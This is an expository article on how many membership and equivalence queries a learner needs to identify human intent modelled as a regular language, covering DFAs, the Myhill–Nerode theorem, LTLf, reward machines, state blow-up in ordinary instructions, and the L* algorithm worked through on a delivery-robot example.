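# Query complexity of learning human intent modelled as a regular language

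## Intent as a set of acceptable histories

Query complexity is the number of questions a learner must ask to identify something unknown. A person's intent for a task that unfolds over time can be modelled as the set of histories, or sequences of events, that the person would accept. If a finite amount of memory is enough to judge every history, this set is a regular language, a type of set computer scientists have studied since the 1950s. Active automata learning is the study of how to identify such a set by asking questions about it. It took its present form in 1987, when Dana Angluin described a learner that asks a teacher two kinds of question. Results in the field include upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed.

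### Why order and memory matter

The final state alone is not enough to tell whether someone followed many everyday instructions. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives two examples: always close a door after opening it, and bring coffee only after someone has requested it. A cup on the desk looks the same whether or not anyone asked for it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from numerical rewards, the standard reward depends only on the present state and action. Such a reward, called Markovian, cannot express either instruction unless the state records the relevant piece of the past.

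*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly richer example. A robot moving over a grid of coloured tiles should reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. To judge the water rule, an observer has to remember two bits: whether the robot is wet now, and whether it has already recharged while wet. These are enough because most of what happened doesn't affect the verdict. Storing the entire past in the state would also work, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the past.

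Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward. In their simplest example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and its designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good must give the two actions the same value in each state, which makes the forbidden policy equally good too. This failure has little to do with memory, and it goes away if the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats the forbidden one. But the theorem also covers tasks that consist of an ordering over whole trajectories, and a division of trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones is an ordering with two ranks.

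The alternative to a reward is to judge each history as a whole to be acceptable or not. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a task specification as a subset of the possible traces. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) gives the example "avoid lava", which specifies the set of traces that never enter a lava tile. The histories that satisfy both of two rules are the intersection of two sets, and those that satisfy at least one are the union. Adding two reward functions, by contrast, can produce very different behaviour depending on their relative scales.

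Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also give an example in which a learned reward fails but a set of acceptable histories would not. They fitted a reward to demonstrations in which the robot recharged and kept out of the lava, and it reproduced that behaviour. Then they removed one charging tile from the grid. With the same reward and the same discount factor for future rewards, the best-scoring path now ran through the lava. They concede that a different discount factor would have avoided this, but somebody would have to notice the problem and retune it.

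One limitation of this model is that each history is either acceptable or not, with no degrees in between. The goal "run as fast as possible" does not define a set of acceptable runs, because for any run there might be a faster one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest replacing such a goal with a yes-or-no task like "win the race", which works in some cases but looks contrived in others.

### Alphabets, histories and automata

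Defining which sets need only finite memory starts with an alphabet, a finite set of *k* events. A history, also called a "word" or "trace", is any finite sequence of these events, including the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened. Even a small alphabet has infinitely many histories, because they can be of any finite length.

A delivery robot's history is a sequence of three kinds of event: *p* (it picks up an item), *d* (it delivers) and *o* (anything else). The robot's owner accepts a history if the robot never picks up a second item while carrying one and ends up carrying nothing. The history *pd* is acceptable, and so is *dpd*, because delivering with empty hands is harmless. The history *p* is not acceptable, because the robot still holds the item, and neither is *ppd*, because the robot picks up a second item before delivering the first.

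An observer who wants to be able to give the verdict at any moment only needs to track which of three situations the robot is in.

| Situation | Next event *p* | Next event *d* | Next event *o* | Acceptable if the history ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (start) | Carrying | Empty-handed | Empty-handed | Yes |
| Carrying | Spoiled | Empty-handed | Carrying | No |
| Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled | No |

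This table is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA over an alphabet Σ consists of a finite set *Q* of states, a start state, a transition function δ : *Q* × Σ → *Q* that gives the next state for each state and event, and a set *F* ⊆ *Q* of accepting states. It accepts a history if following δ event by event from the start state leads to a state in *F*. On *popd*, the robot goes from empty-handed to carrying at the first *p*, stays there through the *o*, and is spoiled from the second *p* on, so the automaton rejects the history. Carrying and spoiled are both rejecting states, but a history that ends in carrying can still become acceptable with a delivery, while a spoiled history has no acceptable continuation.

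A regular language is a set of histories that some DFA accepts exactly. Many sets are not regular. For example, if the robot had a cart of unlimited size and the person wanted it to deliver every item it had loaded, a judge would have to remember how many items are on the cart. That number has no upper limit, so a finite set of states cannot keep track of it. If the cart held at most ten items, the set would be regular.

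The choice of alphabet limits which preferences can be learned. The automaton cannot distinguish between events that are all recorded as *o*. If the owner also minds when the robot knocks over a vase, and no event in the alphabet records it, no number of questions about sequences of *p*, *d* and *o* will reveal this preference.

### States as classes of beginnings

Whoever builds an automaton chooses its states, and a learner who can only ask whether histories are acceptable never sees them. Learning is possible because the states can be recovered from the answers alone, as John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957.

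Two histories are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always produces histories that are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) writes this as *u* ∼ *v* if, for all *w*, the history *uw* belongs to the language exactly when *vw* does. In the delivery example, the empty history, *o* and *pd* are equivalent because each leaves the robot empty-handed with no violations, so the same continuations are acceptable after each. The histories *p* and *po* belong to a second class, and *pp* and *ppd* to a third.

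Two beginnings fall into different classes when some continuation, called a separating sequence, is acceptable after one and not after the other. The beginnings *p* and *pp* are both unacceptable on their own, but the continuation *d* separates them because *pd* is acceptable and *ppd* is not. The empty history is acceptable, so the empty continuation separates it from both.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a set of histories is regular if and only if it has finitely many of these classes, and the smallest DFA for the set has exactly one state per class. If two histories lead to the same state of a DFA for the set, the DFA accepts the same continuations of both, so they are equivalent. The DFA therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA in which the event *a* leads from the class of *u* to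 the class of *ua*. The choice of *u* within its class does not matter, because if *u* and *v* agree on all continuations, they agree on those that begin with *a*. This DFA has one state per class, and any other DFA of that size for the set differs from it only in the names of its states.

This smallest DFA has *n* states. For the delivery robot, *n* = 3 and *k* = 3. For the unlimited cart, each number of loaded items gives a different class, because *i* deliveries empty the cart after exactly *i* pickups but not after any larger number. There are therefore infinitely many classes, so this set is not regular.

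The theorem also makes *n* a fair measure of how complicated an intention is, because *n* counts the differences between past histories that could affect the person's later verdicts, however the rule is written.

### Rules written in temporal logic

Few people would write down an automaton to explain what they want. A more readable notation is linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analysed in 2013. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→). **G** means "at every moment until the end", **F** means "at some moment from now on", **X** means "at the next moment, and there is one", and *a* **U** *b* means that *b* happens at some point and *a* holds until then. Three formulas show the style, for histories with one event per step:

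- **F** *d*: a delivery happens at some point.
- **G**(*p* → **F** *d*): every pickup is later followed by a delivery.
- **G**(*p* → **X**(¬*p* **U** *d*)): every pickup is later followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between.

The last of these formulas expresses the delivery intention exactly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes it as the wish of a user who knows what a service robot should do but cannot write it in logic. The second formula is easy to mistake for the third. Both accept *pd* and reject *p*, but only the second accepts *ppd*.

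A formula can have a different meaning in the finite version of the logic. Over infinite sequences, **G** **F** *d* means that deliveries keep happening forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over a finite history it requires only that the last event be a delivery.

Every LTLf formula defines a regular language, but some regular languages have no LTLf formula. The standard example is the set of histories of even length, which LTLf cannot express because it has no way to count in cycles. The intention "alternate between the two corridors, whatever else you do in between" can be written in LTLf. "Leave the lamp as you found it" cannot be when the only event is a press of the toggle switch, because it requires an even number of presses. Results about learning DFAs therefore apply to every intention that can be written in LTLf and to some that cannot.

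### Who models intent this way

The approach fits robotics best. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates spoken-style instructions into temporal logic before planning, so that one formula can express ordering, eventual achievement and avoidance. The planner produces behaviour that provably satisfies the formula, but the system relies on inspection of the translation to check whether the formula expresses what the user meant. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), engineers obtain such formulas in two ways. Either somebody states the rule, in logic or in words that software translates, or software infers it from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. Learning by queries resembles the second way, except that the learner picks the examples.

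Reward machines apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) attaches rewards to the states and transitions of a finite-state machine instead of to the environment alone. In its running example, an agent should bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent has the coffee, then moves to a second state and gives a reward of one when the agent reaches the office. If the agent breaks a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. A reward machine outputs numbers where a DFA accepts or rejects, but it distinguishes between histories in the same way and has the same limit, so it cannot reward an agent according to an unbounded count of visits to a place. More recently, *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects them to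 a robot's camera input.

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, make the much larger claim that formal languages can serve as a framework for modelling human preferences and values in general. They hold that existing formalisms are expressive enough to capture the richness of those values. In support, they cite engineers' use of temporal logic to specify tasks, reward machines, and "shields", automata that block unsafe actions while a system runs. This practice is good evidence that the formalism is usable but weak evidence about values, since engineers chose those tasks partly because they could formalise them. The technical part of the paper, a learner that copes with wrong answers, does not depend on the larger claim.

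### The two questions and what it means to count them

The learner knows the alphabet but not the automaton or how many states it has. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) sets out the questions the learner may ask a teacher who knows the target.

In a membership query, the learner presents one history and the teacher answers whether it is acceptable. For instance, the learner may ask the robot's owner about *ppd*, and the owner answers no. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) puts such questions to a language model, for example "is it ok to visit the red tile and then the blue tile?"

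In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA as its hypothesis, and the teacher answers whether it captures the intent exactly. If it does not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a history on which the hypothesis and the intent disagree. Suppose the learner has not yet discovered the spoiled state and proposes the two-state automaton for "every pickup is later followed by a delivery". The owner says no and may offer *ppd* as a counterexample, but could equally offer *opopd*, or twenty *o*'s followed by *ppd*.

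Angluin assumes nothing about which counterexample the teacher returns, so a successful method has to work with any of them. One hidden automaton therefore has many possible teachers, as *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) observes. Angluin's 1987 paper, which introduced the learning algorithm L\*, calls a teacher who answers both kinds of question a minimally adequate teacher. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) distinguishes two requirements that this places on answers to equivalence queries: every counterexample must be genuine, and the teacher must confirm only correct hypotheses.

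Without the second question, the learner could be sure it had finished only if it knew a limit on *n* or some other restriction on what the owner might want. Any finite collection of labelled histories is consistent with infinitely many automata. Without such a restriction, a learner that has asked about every history of up to ten events still cannot rule out that the owner objects to some history of eleven. The learner needs to be sure because Angluin's standard of success is exact identification, which requires it to stop and output one hypothesis that is right on every history.

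Query complexity treats learning as a game. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes the learner as trying to identify the language with as few calls to the teacher as possible. An upper bound is a number of queries that some learner never exceeds, whatever the intent and however unhelpful the counterexamples. A lower bound is a number that every learner can be forced to reach. Both are functions of *n*, of *k*, and often of *m*, the length of the longest counterexample. The length matters because the learner has to find where in a counterexample its hypothesis went wrong, and a longer one has more places to check. The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that a number of queries polynomial in these quantities is enough.

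The query count excludes the learner's computing time and the teacher's effort. A membership query counts as one whether the history has three events or three thousand. An equivalence query also counts as one, although answering "yes" means judging infinitely many histories at once, and Angluin doubted in 1988 that a human expert could be expected to answer such queries correctly. Counting the two kinds separately is therefore more informative than adding them up when the teacher is human. In the bounds, *k* depends on the alphabet chosen by whoever sets up the model, *m* on the counterexamples the teacher chooses, and *n* on the intention itself once the alphabet is fixed.

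## How many states an ordinary intention needs

Bounds on the number of questions grow with the number of states, *n*, and the alphabet size, *k*. The length of the sentence stating the intention is a poor predictor of either number. Some short instructions need thousands of states, and some long lists of rules need only two.

### Chores in any order

Suppose someone wants five chores done by the end of the day, in any order. The alphabet has one event per chore, and a history is acceptable if each event occurs in it at least once. The DFA has to keep track of which chores are done. If one partial history includes the laundry and another does not, the DFA must distinguish them, because adding the chores missing from the first makes it acceptable, but adding the same chores to the second leaves the laundry undone. The same argument separates any two different sets of finished chores, so each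 set needs its own state. For *j* chores, *n* = 2^*j*, which is 32 states for five chores and 1,024 for ten.

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same growth in reward machines. An agent looking for the quickest way through *N* unordered subtasks may also have to explore up to *N*! orders, or about 3.6 million for ten subtasks.

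Small changes to the instruction make a large difference to *n*. If the chores must follow a fixed order, the DFA only has to track how many are done, so *j* + 1 states are enough. The same number is enough if the chores are interchangeable, such as washing ten identical plates, and the alphabet records only "a plate was washed". The any-order instruction is also short in temporal logic, where it is written **F** *c*₁ ∧ **F** *c*₂ ∧ … with one term per chore. For ten chores, its syntax tree has 29 nodes.

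A learner who knows what form the intention takes can ignore most of this. Suppose the learner knows that the person requires some subset of the *j* chores, in any order, but not which subset. To test the laundry, it asks about a history that contains every other chore. If the person accepts the history, the laundry is optional, and otherwise it is required. One such question per chore identifies the subset, so with ten chores, ten questions are enough to learn an intention whose DFA may have 1,024 states. Fewer questions are not always enough, because there are 2^*j* possible subsets and each answer is yes or no.

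The ten questions are enough only if the assumption about the form is true. If the person also wants the laundry done before the ironing, a learner that always lists the laundry first will never find out. A learner that allows for any DFA would eventually discover the rule about order, but only by working out all the states. *n* measures how much a judge must remember, and a well-informed learner may need far fewer than *n* questions.

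### Joining several rules

A DFA can check two rules at once by running the DFAs for both side by side. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) describes this construction, in which each state is a pair made of one state from each DFA. Combining an *n*₁-state rule with an *n*₂-state rule therefore gives at most *n*₁ × *n*₂ states. The chores reach this maximum, since each chore on its own needs two states, done and not done, and combining *j* of them needs all 2ʲ.

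*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent performs two ordering tasks in parallel. A task of the form "*a*, and later *b*" needs three states, and the single DFA for both tasks has nine.

Often the smallest DFA is much smaller than the product. For the recharging robot of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the rules about lava, recharging and drying off need two, two and three states respectively, so the product has twelve. But once the robot has broken the lava rule or the drying rule, nothing it does later can make the history acceptable, so the eight product states that involve a violation merge into one. The other four record whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged, so *n* = 5.

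Prohibitions need few states for the same reason. "Never do any of these fifty things" needs two states, however long the list. An intention needs many states when different histories can leave different combinations of its requirements unfinished.

Repetition can also make an automaton large. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) studies task machines that call other machines, much as a program calls subroutines. In one family, each level has a three-state machine that calls the machine below it twice. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 20 transitions, while the equivalent single machine has 1,024 and cannot be compressed. Hierarchy does not always help. If each machine has only two states and makes one call, the equivalent single machine has two states however many levels there are, while the hierarchy grows with each level.

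One response is to learn several small DFAs that must all accept, instead of one large one. Lauffer and colleagues do this from labelled examples. Every DFA must accept all the good histories, and each bad history must be rejected by at least one DFA. On demonstrations from a robot task similar to the lava example, their method recovered the task exactly, whereas a single DFA from earlier work permitted a sequence that the task forbids. The search is harder than for a single DFA, but with ten examples of two-symbol tasks it found up to eleven DFAs within a ten-minute limit. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree of examples used in this search with a more compact automaton. Both methods learn from a fixed set of examples and make no queries.

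### Letters built from propositions

In the delivery robot example, one event happened at a time. Many systems describe each moment by which propositions are true, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine" and "the door is open". Each letter is then one combination of true and false propositions, so *p* propositions give *k* = 2^*p* letters.

The office world in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has eight propositions, one for each kind of special location, and so 256 letters. Its Coffee task is to visit the coffee machine and then the office. Three states are enough for this task, but the transition table has 3 × 256 = 768 entries. Nearly all of them are redundant, because only two of the eight propositions affect the verdict. A learner who knew which two would need only four letters. Knowing the building's layout would also help, because only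 nine of the 256 letters can occur if no two special locations share a square.

Alphabets of this size are close to the largest that learners can handle. In *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement*, Henry, Mousavi and colleagues put the practical limit of current methods at a few hundred symbols. An alphabet built from nine or ten propositions exceeds that limit.

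Large alphabets also include cases that the person may never have considered. Hsiung and colleagues (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, found that six of 14 standard tasks from two simulated worlds were ambiguous. These tasks allowed two things to happen in either order, but their definitions did not cover both happening at the same moment. Hsiung and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by adding a state for that case, in which the agent still has to do one of the two things again. Another designer might reasonably have counted both as done.

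### From a formula to an automaton

A formula in LTLf can be much shorter than its DFA, partly because it can refer to positions counted from the end of a history. A short formula with a chain of nine **X** operators can express "the tenth-last event was a delivery". A DFA reads from the front, and the history could end after any event, so its state must always record which of the last ten events were deliveries, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states.

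In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially. For example, a receptionist might read out badge numbers during the day and admit a visitor only if the visitor's number was among them. Each number has *r* binary digits, and the events are single digits plus markers for "new number" and "visitor at the door". An LTLf formula whose length grows roughly as the square of *r* can express this rule by comparing numbers digit by digit. The DFA, however, needs a different state for each set of numbers that could have been read out. There are 2^*r* possible numbers and so 2^(2^*r*) possible sets, which is more than four billion for numbers with five binary digits. This is the chores problem again, with one chore per badge number, except that writing the numbers in digits keeps the formula short.

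*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives a doubly exponential upper bound on DFA size for LTLf. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) proves a matching lower bound for LTL, the version of the logic that describes infinite sequences. For formulas of length proportional to *r*, a DFA that reads a finite encoding of those sequences needs at least 2^(2^*r*) states.

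*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) points to evidence that the formulas people write in practice tend not to cause the doubly exponential growth. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same event, should in theory be exponentially smaller than the DFA. Yet *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) found that the two had the same number of states on one family of test problems, and that the nondeterministic one was slightly larger on two others. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites an earlier comparison in which the smallest DFAs tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic automata that existing tools produced.

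### The automata in benchmark tasks

Researchers test learners on tasks with very small automata. Roy and Huang use 36 LTLf formulas based on patterns that occur in practice, 16 of them set in four standard simulated environments. The formulas include "*a* happens and later *b*", "every *a* is eventually followed by *b*" and "no *a* until *b*, and then eventually *c*". Each formula's smallest DFA has two to four states. The Coffee task needs three states, the lava task five and the pair of ordering tasks nine.

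These counts are weak evidence about what people want in general, because the formulas of Roy and Huang have at most seven nodes in their syntax trees, and a formula for doing three chores in any order needs eight. The benchmarks do show that many useful single instructions need few states. A household's full set of wishes for a robot would combine dozens of such instructions, and its *n* would depend mostly on how many of them can be unfinished at the same time.

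### Learning the parts separately

If a large automaton consists of small, loosely connected parts, a learner can try to learn each part over its own small alphabet. Henry and colleagues built COALA, which does this without knowing the parts in advance. Each part responds only to its own events, and an event shared by several parts can occur only when all of them allow it.

The chores fit this scheme after a small change. COALA requires every beginning of an acceptable history to be acceptable, but a day with unfinished chores is unacceptable. The fix is to add an event, "leave the house", and change the rule so that the person may leave only when all the chores are done. With ten chores, the DFA for this rule has 1,025 states, one for each set of finished chores and one for violations. It splits into ten three-state parts, each with an alphabet of two events, one chore and "leave".

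COALA starts by treating every event as a separate part, which assumes that no event affects any other. A local learner for each part asks membership queries about its own events. A translation layer adds events from the other parts to each query, so that the teacher receives a complete history. When the local learners are ready, COALA combines their hypotheses into one equivalence query.

In the example, the learner for "leave" queries whether leaving at once is allowed. The answer is no, so its hypothesis is that leaving is never allowed. The teacher then gives a counterexample in which leaving is allowed after all the chores are done. "Leave" therefore depends on other events, so COALA forms larger alphabets that contain both "leave" and those events, and relearns those parts, reusing the old answers.

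Henry and colleagues compared COALA with the standard algorithm L\* on more than 630 systems. Four results from their two realistic models, a cloud management system and a set of producers and consumers sharing a buffer, show the scale of the savings:

| System | States | Membership queries, L\* | Membership queries, COALA | Equivalence queries, L\* | Equivalence queries, COALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
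| Cloud, smallest | 690 | 2,740,128 | 7,686 | 88 | 106 |
| Cloud, largest | 10,824 | 91,178,900 | 33,616 | 227 | 111 |
| Producers, medium | 662 | 2,523,625 | 379 | 91 | 24 |
| Producers, largest | 30,344 | 222,567,729 | 2,454 | 193 | 34 |

The savings depend on components running in parallel. On 328 mostly sequential models, COALA brought little benefit and needed more equivalence queries than L\*. The experiments assumed a teacher who always returns the shortest counterexample.

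A person could answer COALA's membership queries as easily as any others, because each one concerns a whole history. "May I leave if I have done everything except the laundry?" is a natural question, and the well-informed learner asked the same one about the chores. The equivalence queries are no easier than before, since the person still has to judge the combined rule, and few people could reliably find the shortest counterexample.

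Questions about a single part in isolation would be harder for a person to answer, because they must set aside every other objection to say whether a history is acceptable "as far as the laundry is concerned". But a person who rejects a history can often say why, for instance "you forgot the laundry". COALA isn't told which part caused a rejection, and may attribute it to the wrong part until later answers correct the mistake. Roy and Huang let their learner ask for such explanations, for instance whether something required is missing or whether events happened in the wrong order. Correct answers reduced the number of membership queries by up to 16%, though the answers came from a simulated teacher.

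### Intentions that need counting

The ordinary wish "return as many tools as you borrowed" is not regular because, as with the unlimited cart, the number of tools still out has no upper limit.

The intention becomes regular if nobody may have more than *c* tools out at once. The DFA then needs one state for each number from 0 to *c*, and one more for violations such as returning a tool that was never borrowed. For a cap of ten, that is twelve states. Levina and colleagues likewise require finite bounds on every quantity their numeric reward machines track, such as the number of boxes left to collect. Without those bounds, translating a numeric reward machine into an ordinary one would produce infinitely many states.

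Real borrowing always has some limit, and any set of histories with a maximum length is finite and therefore regular. So the objection that people's intentions are not regular has little force on its own. The number of states is a more serious difficulty, and it depends on what the judge has to remember below the cap. With three kinds of tool, each counted separately and capped at ten, the DFA needs 11^3 + 1 = 1,332 states. If the person also wants the tools returned in the reverse of the order they were borrowed, with at most ten out in total, the DFA must record the whole sequence of outstanding tools, and *n* rises to 88,574.

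## How a learner identifies an automaton by asking questions

A learner with no prior information about the form of an intention has to discover the automaton's states one by one. L\*, the algorithm in Angluin's 1987 paper, records the person's answers in a table, builds a hypothesis from the table and uses each counterexample to enlarge the table. Later learners ask fewer questions but still tell states apart by finding separating sequences.

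### The table of beginnings and continuations

Each row of the table is labelled with a beginning and each column with a continuation. Each entry records whether the person accepts the beginning followed by the continuation, so the entry in row *pp* and column *d* is the answer to a membership query about *ppd*. The upper rows are for the beginnings that the learner uses as states, and the lower rows extend these by one event to show which state each event leads to.

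Beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because some continuation in the table separates them. Beginnings with the same row may still differ on a continuation the learner has not tried, but L\* treats them as leading to the same state until an answer shows otherwise.

Before the learner can build a hypothesis, the table must have two properties, which *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* defines as follows:

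- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If some row does not, an event leads to a state that the hypothesis would lack. The learner moves that beginning to the upper part and asks about its extensions.
- The table is consistent if, whenever two beginnings in the upper part have the same row, adding the same event to both again gives two equal rows. Suppose *u* and *v* have the same row but *ua* and *va* differ on the continuation *w*. Then *aw* separates *u* from *v*, and the learner adds it as a column.

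Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state of the hypothesis. The row of the empty history is the start state, and the event *a* leads from the row of *u* to the row of *ua*. A state is accepting if its entry for the empty continuation is "yes". Closedness guarantees that every event leads to some state, and consistency guarantees that it leads to only one.

### L\* and the delivery robot

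In the delivery example, the robot must carry only one item at a time and end empty-handed. The learner knows only the events *p*, *d* and *o*. It starts with the empty history as its only beginning and the empty continuation as its only column.

The owner accepts the empty history, *d*, and *o*, but rejects *p*. The table is not closed, because no row in the upper part matches the "no" entry for *p*. The learner moves *p* to the upper part and asks about *pp*, *pd*, and *po*.

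| Part | Beginning | Empty continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes |
| Upper | *p* | no |
| Lower | *d* | yes |
| Lower | *o* | yes |
| Lower | *pp* | no |
| Lower | *pd* | yes |
| Lower | *po* | no |

After seven membership queries, the table is closed and consistent and gives a hypothesis with two states. A pickup leads to the rejecting state, and a delivery leads back to the accepting state. This automaton accepts any sequence in which every pickup is later followed by a delivery, so it wrongly accepts *ppd*. The learner makes its first equivalence query, and the owner answers no and returns *ppd* as a counterexample.

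Angluin's original algorithm adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the upper part of the table. The rows for *p* and *pp* are now both "no", but *pd* is acceptable and *ppd* is not. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds *d* as a column. The new column has "yes" for *p* and "no" for *pp*, which reveals the third state.

The learner only needed *pp* and *d* from the counterexample. If it adds nothing else, the final table is:

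| Part | Beginning | Empty continuation | Continuation *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes | yes |
| Upper | *p* | no | yes |
| Upper | *pp* | no | no |
| Lower | *d* | yes | yes |
| Lower | *o* | yes | yes |
| Lower | *pd* | yes | yes |
| Lower | *po* | no | yes |
| Lower | *ppp* | no | no |
| Lower | *ppd* | no | no |
| Lower | *ppo* | no | no |

The three different rows correspond to the states empty-handed, carrying and spoiled, and the owner answers yes to the second equivalence query. The table has 20 entries, but *d*, *pd* and *ppd* each appear twice, so it contains 17 distinct histories. The owner supplied *ppd*, so the learner makes 16 membership queries, in addition to the two equivalence queries. The original algorithm also keeps *ppd* in the upper part and asks about its extensions, which gives 13 rows and 22 distinct histories but no new states.

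Some of the 16 questions would seem odd to a person. After the owner has rejected *ppd*, the learner still asks about *ppdd*, *pppd* and *ppod*, because it has not ruled out that other actions could make up for a second pickup.

### Why at most *n* − 1 hypotheses fail

The states of a hypothesis have different rows, so they belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, and there are only *n* of these. Every counterexample adds at least one state. Since the first hypothesis has at least one state, the hypothesis reaches *n* states after at most *n* − 1 counterexamples.

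A hypothesis with *n* states must be correct, because the table then has exactly one row for each class. Two beginnings with the same row are therefore equivalent, and every transition leads to the right state. The learner makes at most *n* equivalence queries, including the last one, which is answered "yes". For the delivery robot, two hypotheses could have failed, but only one did.

*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* contains a computer-checked proof that L\* stops for every regular language, provided the teacher's answers are consistent and every counterexample is genuine. The automaton it outputs never has more states than the smallest DFA for the intention, though it may have fewer if the teacher approves a wrong hypothesis.

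The number of states limits the number of table entries. The upper part ends up with *n* beginnings, each with *k* extensions. Every beginning except the empty history is an extension of a shorter one, so the table has *kn* + 1 rows. It starts with one column and gains at most one for each failed hypothesis, so it has at most *n* columns and *n*(*kn* + 1) = *kn*² + *n* entries. The University of Oxford lecture notes give a slightly larger figure, *n*²(*k* + 1), because they count the beginnings separately from the extensions.

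This derivation assumes that each counterexample adds only one beginning and one continuation. In the original L\*, a counterexample of length *m* can add *m* beginnings, each with *k* extensions. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives a bound of O(*kn*²*m*) membership queries, where O means "up to a constant factor". With ten states, three events and counterexamples of length 100, the original table can have up to 27,310 entries, compared with 310 for the smaller table.

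### Finding the error in a counterexample

To keep the table small, the learner has to find the useful part of the counterexample. Ron Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how in work published in 1989 and 1993. Isberner and Steffen (2014) summarise the result in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*. One continuation from the counterexample is enough for progress, and the learner can find it with about log₂ *m* membership queries.

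Suppose the owner had answered the first equivalence query with twenty *o*'s followed by *ppd*, a history of 23 events. The two-state hypothesis takes a wrong transition somewhere along it. The learner cuts the history at some point, replaces everything before the cut with the beginning that represents the state the hypothesis has reached there, and asks about the resulting history.

If the cut is at the very start, nothing changes and the owner's verdict is "no". If the cut is at the end, only the beginning for the last state remains. Here that is the empty history, which the owner accepts. So there must be two neighbouring cuts between which the verdict changes, and the event between them is where the hypothesis goes wrong. The learner finds such a pair by repeatedly halving the range:

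| Cut after event | Beginning for the hypothesis's state | History to ask about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (empty) | nine *o*'s, then *ppd* | no |
| 17 | (empty) | three *o*'s, then *ppd* | no |
| 20 | (empty) | *ppd* | no |
| 21 | *p* | *ppd* | no |
| 22 | *p* | *pd* | yes |

The verdict changes at the 22nd event, the second pickup. The rest of the history is *d*, the continuation that the table lacked. Only three of the five histories require a new question, because *ppd* appears twice and the owner has already judged *pd*. The original L\* would have added 23 beginnings to the upper part of the table, bringing it to 76 rows.

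As *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* explains, halving works even though the verdicts are not sorted and could change back and forth several times, because the two ends of the range always have different verdicts. The verdict in the middle therefore differs from the verdict at one of the ends, and the learner continues with the half between those two. Isberner and Steffen describe the method as "quite tricky" to implement correctly and mention that people have sometimes disputed its correctness. They reduce it to finding two unequal neighbours in a sequence of zeros and ones that starts with 0 and ends with 1.

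The new hypothesis may still misclassify the old counterexample. In a worked example in the University of Oxford notes, the intended language contains the strings whose number of *b*'s leaves a remainder of three when divided by four. The teacher returns *bbb* as a counterexample to both the first and second hypotheses. A learner that checked each new hypothesis against the answers it already had would have found the second error without another equivalence query.

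### Discrimination trees

Even the ten-row table requires unnecessary questions. The column *d* separates the carrying state from the spoiled state, but the learner also fills it in for the rows *d*, *o* and *pd*. The owner accepts all three, so the robot cannot be in either state after any of them.

*Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) describes the discrimination tree that Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani introduced in 1994 to replace the table. Each branching point holds a continuation, and each leaf is a state. To find the state that a history leads to, the learner starts at the root, asks about the history followed by the continuation there, and takes the branch for the answer. It does the same at each branching point until it reaches a leaf. This procedure is called sifting.

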